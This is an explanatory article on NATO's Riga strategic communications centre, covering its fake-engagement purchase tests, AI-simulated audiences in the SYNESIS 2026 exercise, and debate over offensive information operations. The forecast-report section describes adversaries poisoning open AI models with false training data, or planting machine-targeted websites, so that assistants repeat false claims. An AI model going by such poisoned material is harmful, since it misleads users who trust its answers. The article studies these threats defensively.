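| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 97 | 99 | 99 | 93 | 79 |
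| Instagram | 92 | 96 | 100 | 99 | 84 |
| X | 74 | 83 | 82 | 62 | 43 |
| YouTube | 97 | 92 | 90 | 79 | 56 |
| TikTok | 100 | 85 | 97 | 100 | 68 or 83 |
| VKontakte | – | 100 | 100 | 99 | 70 |
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100 |

(The report gives two different figures for TikTok in 2025.)

For years, most platforms removed almost nothing. In another edition of *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) had hoped that new EU legislation would make a difference, but 86 per cent of what they bought was still online after four weeks. They had spent 58 euros on 44 posts, and suggested that the experiment had probably escaped notice because it was so small.

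Bay and Fredheim gave a good reason in 2019 for platforms to act on even a few hundred fake likes on a harmless post. The accounts that served the researchers also worked for other customers, so a company that left them alone was leaving those customers' manipulation in place too. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk added that a hostile actor could split a large campaign into many small ones, which weakens the case for a platform with limited staff to concentrate on large campaigns.

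In autumn 2025 the Centre ran a larger test, using about 30,000 fake accounts to engage with 126 posts on seven platforms. Every platform it had tested before did better than in 2024. On average, the platforms removed 50 per cent of the accounts within five weeks, the highest rate in the series. That average somewhat overstates their performance, because it gives each platform equal weight and VKontakte's removal rate rose from 2 per cent in 2024 to 96 per cent. Without VKontakte, the average would be 43 per cent. TikTok removed only 4 per cent of the accounts. When the researchers sent it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the others.

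The 2025 researchers found that the other material the fake accounts promoted was still mostly cryptocurrency scams and advertising, but some accounts on Facebook, X, YouTube and TikTok were spreading praise of China's armed forces. The researchers could not tell who had paid for this. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the researchers' own cryptocurrency payments to ten sellers and could reliably do so for four. One of those four sellers, probably based in Russia, had received about 265,000 dollars at a single address in 26 months. Its business was especially brisk in 2024, a year of many elections, and fell sharply afterwards.

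## Artificial intelligence and simulated audiences, 2025 to 2026

Since 2024 the Centre has been building artificial audiences so that officials can test a response to a crisis and see how a simulated public reacts. The Centre's purchased-engagement tests could not show how people react to hostile messages, and testing such messages on the public would be slow and hard to justify.

### InfoRange and the AI Laboratory

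The Centre developed its first such platform, InfoRange, with private companies and introduced it shortly before April 2024. InfoRange imitates the networks that carry information and the people who use them. When a team in an exercise publishes a statement, AI generates replies from the public and outside actors. The Centre planned to use InfoRange in Locked Shields 2024, a cyber defence exercise with more than 4,000 expected participants, and NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Decoding the Information Environment* (2024) confirms that it did. Sārts said at the time that InfoRange could train people for both defensive and offensive operations.

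In October 2025 the Centre presented a new unit, the AI Laboratory. Sārts was still recruiting for it, in what he called a very tight labour market, and had arranged to work with several AI laboratories in Europe and the United States, according to BB.LV's *Artificial Intelligence Will Determine the Winner in Future Hybrid and Cognitive Wars* (2025). He wanted it to develop ways of recognising AI-generated content, such as fake images. The tasks that NATO StratCom COE lists for the Laboratory are broader:

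- building synthetic environments and digital twins for training
- simulating audiences
- protecting elections from manipulation
- helping policymakers predict events and make decisions
- improving AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, for use in the information environment

Sārts explained his interest in AI at a forum in Riga Castle that November. He said studies had found AI more persuasive than people, although top experts could still beat it, as BB.LV's *Sarts* (2025) reports. He expected AI to replace social media as the foundation of the information environment, with each person relying on a personal system to understand the world.

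Good evidence supports the first claim, within limits. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or an AI model. When the model had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without that information, it did about as well as a person. But the participants had agreed to a debate and read what their opponent wrote, whereas most people scroll past a stranger's comment under a news story.

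### The February 2026 report

In February 2026 the Centre published *The NextGen Information Environment* (Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili, 2026), a forecast that summarises four meetings it held during 2025 in Cambridge, Oxford and Riga. The 43 named participants included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist David Deutsch, the economist Diane Coyle and Sārts. They talked informally, without prepared papers, and the report does not attribute remarks to individuals. It is based on expert opinion, not experiments, and carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of NATO or the Centre.

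Its main prediction is that AI systems will increasingly select what people see, so hostile operators will target those systems. They might publish material meant for machines to read, or "poison" an openly available model by slipping false data into its training. For example, if someone asks an AI assistant who sent a drone across the border, it could repeat a false answer from a hundred websites that hardly any human has visited.

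Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili also expect adversaries to rehearse campaigns on digital replicas of a population, using much the same technology as the Centre was building for training. They warn that AI systems trained on synthetic audiences could produce distorted results. They think trust in institutions will decline as information becomes more personalised, and that AI could become the most trusted source, although fear of manipulation might turn some people against it. Their most speculative warning is about "neuro-warfare", the use of brain data to predict and manipulate what people think.

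Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili recommend that Europe experiment more and open up more data to companies, but they also want outside audits of automated decisions and human control over any that affect life or liberty. They write that the shift in thinking from defence to offence in strategic communications "has already occurred" and that only its form remains to be settled, but they offer no evidence that allied governments agree.

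### How a simulated society works

The Centre used its own simulated society in an exercise called SYNESIS 2026 in October 2026. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *НАТО испытает искусственный интеллект на учениях по гибридным войнам в Риге* (2026), an article in the Russian parliament's newspaper, relays a statement by Sārts that the society's members are AI agents that have characteristics of real societies and change their behaviour as events develop. Daily Baltic's *Latvia-built AI society helps NATO train against hybrid threats* (2026) reports that teams can see in real time whether they are keeping the public's confidence or losing it to the other side. The Centre's public descriptions do not cover the number of agents, the AI model that runs them, the source of their traits or the scoring formula, so what follows describes how designers generally build such models.

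A simulated audience starts with a profile for each member, giving an age, home region, language, income, favourite news sources and level of trust in the government. The number of members of each kind is based on census figures and surveys. A language model then plays each member. CENTREPEACE's *Copies of the Mind?*, an account of a lecture at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, describes such agents as acting consistently in a given role.

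Sārts's example of an event to simulate is the entry of 19 drones into Poland in September 2025. He says that a major information campaign began four hours later and tried to blame Ukraine instead of Russia. In a simulation of this case, the organisers would send the simulated audience news of the drones and, four simulated hours later, posts claiming that Ukraine had launched them to drag Poland into the war.

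A team playing the Polish government has those four hours to publish its own account. It could release the radar tracks, admit what it does not yet know and ask mayors near the crash sites to pass the information on. It could also wait for investigators to finish, and risk the public hearing the false story first.

The software decides which members see which messages. For each member, the language model receives the profile, a record of what they have already seen and the new message, and produces a reaction. A pensioner who distrusts the government might share the claim about Ukraine, and her neighbours would then see it. Finally, the software asks every member the same question, such as how much they trust the government to handle the incident on a scale from 0 to 100. It then averages the answers.

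The average depends heavily on the designers' assumptions. In the invented example below, one group of members follows the national news and the other relies on channels that spread the hostile campaign. Team A focuses on reassuring the first group, while Team B tries harder to reach the second.

| | Trust among national news followers | Trust among followers of hostile channels | Score if the groups are 70% and 30% | Score if the groups are 90% and 10% |
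|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 62 | 35 | 53.9 | 59.3 |
| Team B | 60 | 50 | 57.0 | 59.0 |

If both teams' actions stay the same, Team B wins clearly when the second group makes up 30 per cent of society and narrowly loses when it makes up 10 per cent.

### SYNESIS 2026

The Centre started planning the exercise with its member countries at a remote conference in October 2025. Teams from 13 countries took part in Riga from 12 to 14 October 2026. Parlamentskaya Gazeta described all 13 as NATO members, but one of the teams came from Ukraine, which is not a member. Latvia's president, Edgars Rinkēvičs, came to watch on the second day.

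The teams had to deal with connected security, political and information problems, prevent panic and keep society functioning. They wrote communication strategies, coordinated agencies and adapted their approach to different groups. Ukraine came first with a team drawn from the foreign ministry, the cabinet secretariat, the Centre for Countering Disinformation, the defence ministry, the armed forces and the state communications security service, according to a foreign ministry announcement reported in Channel 24's *Украина одержала победу на учениях НАТО по стратегическим коммуникациям* (2026).

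Sārts was not allowed to discuss the scenarios in detail, according to Ieva Jakone's interview with him in the Latvian magazine *Ir* (2026). The magazine called the simulated society the first of its kind in the world. InfoRange already had AI-driven audiences in 2024, so the claim can only be true of something narrower, such as the first use of a whole simulated society in an exercise between countries.

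In earlier exercises, people had played the audience. In the statement that Parlamentskaya Gazeta relayed, Sārts argued for replacing them because role-players bring their own assumptions and prejudices, which can be wrong and can reinforce the teams' mistakes. George Mason University's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), on a wargame in which AI played the enemy, makes a similar argument and adds that human experts are expensive and hard to find in large numbers.

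The argument about cost is stronger than the one about bias. A dozen officials cannot convincingly play a whole country, and they cannot forget what one team did before they judge the next. Software can start each team from the same point. But the AI's responses also reflect assumptions from its training data and from the people who wrote the profiles, and these may be harder to spot than a colleague's prejudices. If every team faces the same mistaken model, they may all draw the same wrong conclusions.

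Human judges have problems too, as another exercise showed that year. NATO and Ukrainian officials met in Bydgoszcz, Poland, where the Ukrainians played a hostile state that flooded social media with AI-generated messages during a power cut. A jury of academics and disinformation specialists ruled that the Ukrainians had narrowly lost two scenarios. A German officer thought they had probably lost because they did not stick to a few key messages. One of the Ukrainians replied that in real life the messages change every day, as anyone watching Russia could see. If he was right, the jury may have marked his team down for being realistic. InoSMI, a Russian state outlet, published this account in *НАТО провела учения по противостоянию России. Результаты удивили* (2026), its translation of a Financial Times report.

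### What a good score proves

A team's success at SYNESIS reflects how the model responded to it. Whether the team would have persuaded a real public depends on how closely the model's responses match people's, which researchers have begun to measure for similar systems.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to predict the outcomes of 70 survey experiments in the United States, many of which tested the effect of a message. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, they report a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect match. This suggests that a simulated audience could help a team choose the better of two statements.

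Models have done much worse at imitating particular people. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built AI copies of real Americans from their answers to a long series of questions, then gave both the people and their copies 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's answer and the copy's was only about 0.2. The copies' answers also varied less than the people's, and were more accurate for participants who were well educated, well off and politically moderate.

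That last finding matters most for an exercise like SYNESIS because hostile campaigns target angry, isolated or distrustful people. A model that makes everyone a little too moderate would make such people too easy to win back. Newer AI models may have narrowed the gap since 2025. The Centre could also have calibrated its simulated society on better data than these researchers had, but outsiders would know only if it published a comparison with real people.

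The favourable evidence on SYNESIS itself is more limited. Sārts said that Ukrainian colleagues, who face hybrid warfare every day, had rated the model highly. Their opinion is useful, but it is a judgement about whether the simulation is believable, and a believable simulation can still give wrong predictions. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) found in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that many studies of AI-driven societies rely on this kind of judgement.

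Ukraine's victory is slightly better evidence, because the team with the most experience of real information attacks ought to score well under a good model. But if all 13 teams had been equally good, Ukraine would still have had a one in 13 chance of winning. It might also have won through better teamwork or more skill with AI, which the German officer had noticed among the Ukrainians at Bydgoszcz.

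A stronger test would use a past event. The Centre could give the simulated society only what Poles knew in the first hours after the drones arrived, run the campaign against Ukraine and compare the results with opinion polls from the following days. The recent publications on the NATO StratCom COE home page, the latest dated 2 November 2026, include no evaluation of SYNESIS.

The exercise may have been useful even if its scores were inaccurate. Officials from a foreign ministry, an army and a cyber agency rarely have to agree on a statement within an hour, and they can practise that with a crude model of the public. The danger is that a government might later treat a high score as evidence that a message will work.

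### Has AI given Russia's methods new force?

In the December 2026 podcast, Sārts said that Russia's strategy had hardly changed since the 1970s, when the KGB developed ways to exploit people's fears and doubts. According to Daily Baltic, social media had made the old tactics more powerful, and AI was now doing the same. Sārts had also traced Russian methods to the KGB in his 2017 testimony, and has since added AI to the argument.

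The EU's diplomatic service detected 540 incidents of foreign information manipulation worldwide in its latest annual review, and found that AI-made text, audio and video had gone from experiment to routine use, according to a summary by the Social Science Research Council. These findings cover how often operators act and what tools they use, but not whether anyone believes the material.

OpenAI's findings from October 2026 come closer to answering that. The company had banned accounts behind two foreign campaigns, The Record reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked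 documents and set up a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. Some of the Russian operators' claims spread widely enough that officials denied them.

The Russian campaign supports Sārts's view that AI strengthens old methods. Forging documents and hiding behind a respectable institution were KGB techniques, and AI made the forging easier. But the operators also needed an office, employees and a plausible reason for having the documents. AI helps much more with producing material than with getting people to trust it, which may be why the Iranian comments failed. OpenAI mainly sees what people do with its own products, so campaigns that use other companies' models could look different.

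Latvia had a similar case in August 2026, when accounts on X spread a false story about soldiers dying in an exercise. Some accounts had verification marks and large followings, and some posts included a fake Euronews report. The armed forces judged the network artificial, partly because few real users had engaged with it, according to the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Tiek izplatīta dezinformācija par militārajām mācībām "Baltic Trust 26"*.

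The other finding comes from Latvia's parliamentary election that October. The Centre for East European Policy Studies, a Latvian research institute, analysed 502 public channels on YouTube, Telegram, TikTok, Facebook and X. The volume of pro-Kremlin messages more than doubled in the three months before the vote. Jakone summarises the study as finding that ordinary local users in comment sections spread most of them, rather than channels close to the Kremlin that showed signs of inauthentic activity.

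This weakens the case that AI-run accounts are the main problem, but it does not refute Sārts, who thinks Russia now gives priority to larger countries. The commenters may have picked up their views from earlier propaganda or come to them independently, and counting messages cannot show which. Researchers also cannot be sure of recognising every AI-run account, since a good one would look like an ordinary user. But if most of the commenters were real, removing fake accounts would have left most of the messages in place.

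### From defence to offence

In May 2025, Sārts told a conference in Kyiv that a country could not win a war by staying permanently on the defensive, according to the Kyiv Security Forum's *You can’t win a war by remaining in a permanent defence* (2025). He applied this idea to the West as a whole at the Riga StratCom Dialogue on 3 June 2026. He argued that a side without initiative becomes more vulnerable in both information conflict and conventional war, and that the ability to attack if necessary would matter greatly over the next decade.

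In a news agency text published by bb.lv, Sārts predicted that an AI model would eventually be able to "hack the human mind" as easily as others hack software. The headline, which said he dreamed of doing this, was bb.lv's own wording. He wanted Western countries to adopt such tools early, but to use them within the limits of democracy and their own values. He acknowledged that going on the offensive had ethical, moral and legal aspects, but the agency's text does not describe them.

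The ethical problems are serious, because hacking something means getting into it without permission, and democracy depends on people being free to make up their own minds. According to JBANC (2026), a Baltic American organisation that attended the same conference, Sārts said in his closing remarks that people's biggest weapon is their cognitive agency, meaning their ability to think and decide for themselves. Using a tool to override this ability in Russians is hard to reconcile with a policy of protecting it in Latvians. Its use would be easier to justify against enemy commanders in wartime than against civilians in peacetime, because the laws of war allow many forms of deception.

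*Counter-FIMI* (Colley, 2026), which the Centre published in July, examines much milder forms of offence against people who run hostile campaigns: account removals, sanctions and prosecutions. When European countries banned the Russian broadcaster RT in March 2022, visits to its site from social media fell by 70 per cent and its worldwide traffic by 18 per cent. RT gradually got round the ban with copies of its site and other people's YouTube channels, but this took time and money. Russia also retaliated against Western news outlets. Colley found little evidence that such measures deter a well-funded state for long, and warned that they could escalate a conflict or restrict free speech at home. He still concluded that governments should not rule them out, because they make hostile campaigns more expensive.

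Colley's argument does not extend to covert messaging, which has a discouraging record. In *Unheard Voice*, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory (2022) studied networks of fake accounts that had promoted pro-Western views in Central Asia and the Middle East for almost five years. Most of the posts they reviewed received no more than a handful of likes or shares, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most popular accounts in the data openly declared their connection to the US military.

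Detector Media (2026), a Ukrainian media watchdog, reported on a forum held in Kyiv that May. According to its report, Ukrainians have largely given up appealing to Russians' emotions to stop the war, and the Kremlin's growing control over information makes Russian audiences harder to reach.

Kvurt (2026), the head of the media organisation Internews Ukraine, drew a different lesson from the Riga conference. In *In whose hands is our cognitive security?*, Kvurt argued that societies become more secure when they discuss their own divisions constructively. The 502-channel study gives Latvia a practical reason to take this argument seriously. An attack on Russia's propagandists might reduce the supply of hostile messages, but it would not answer the Latvians who were already repeating them.
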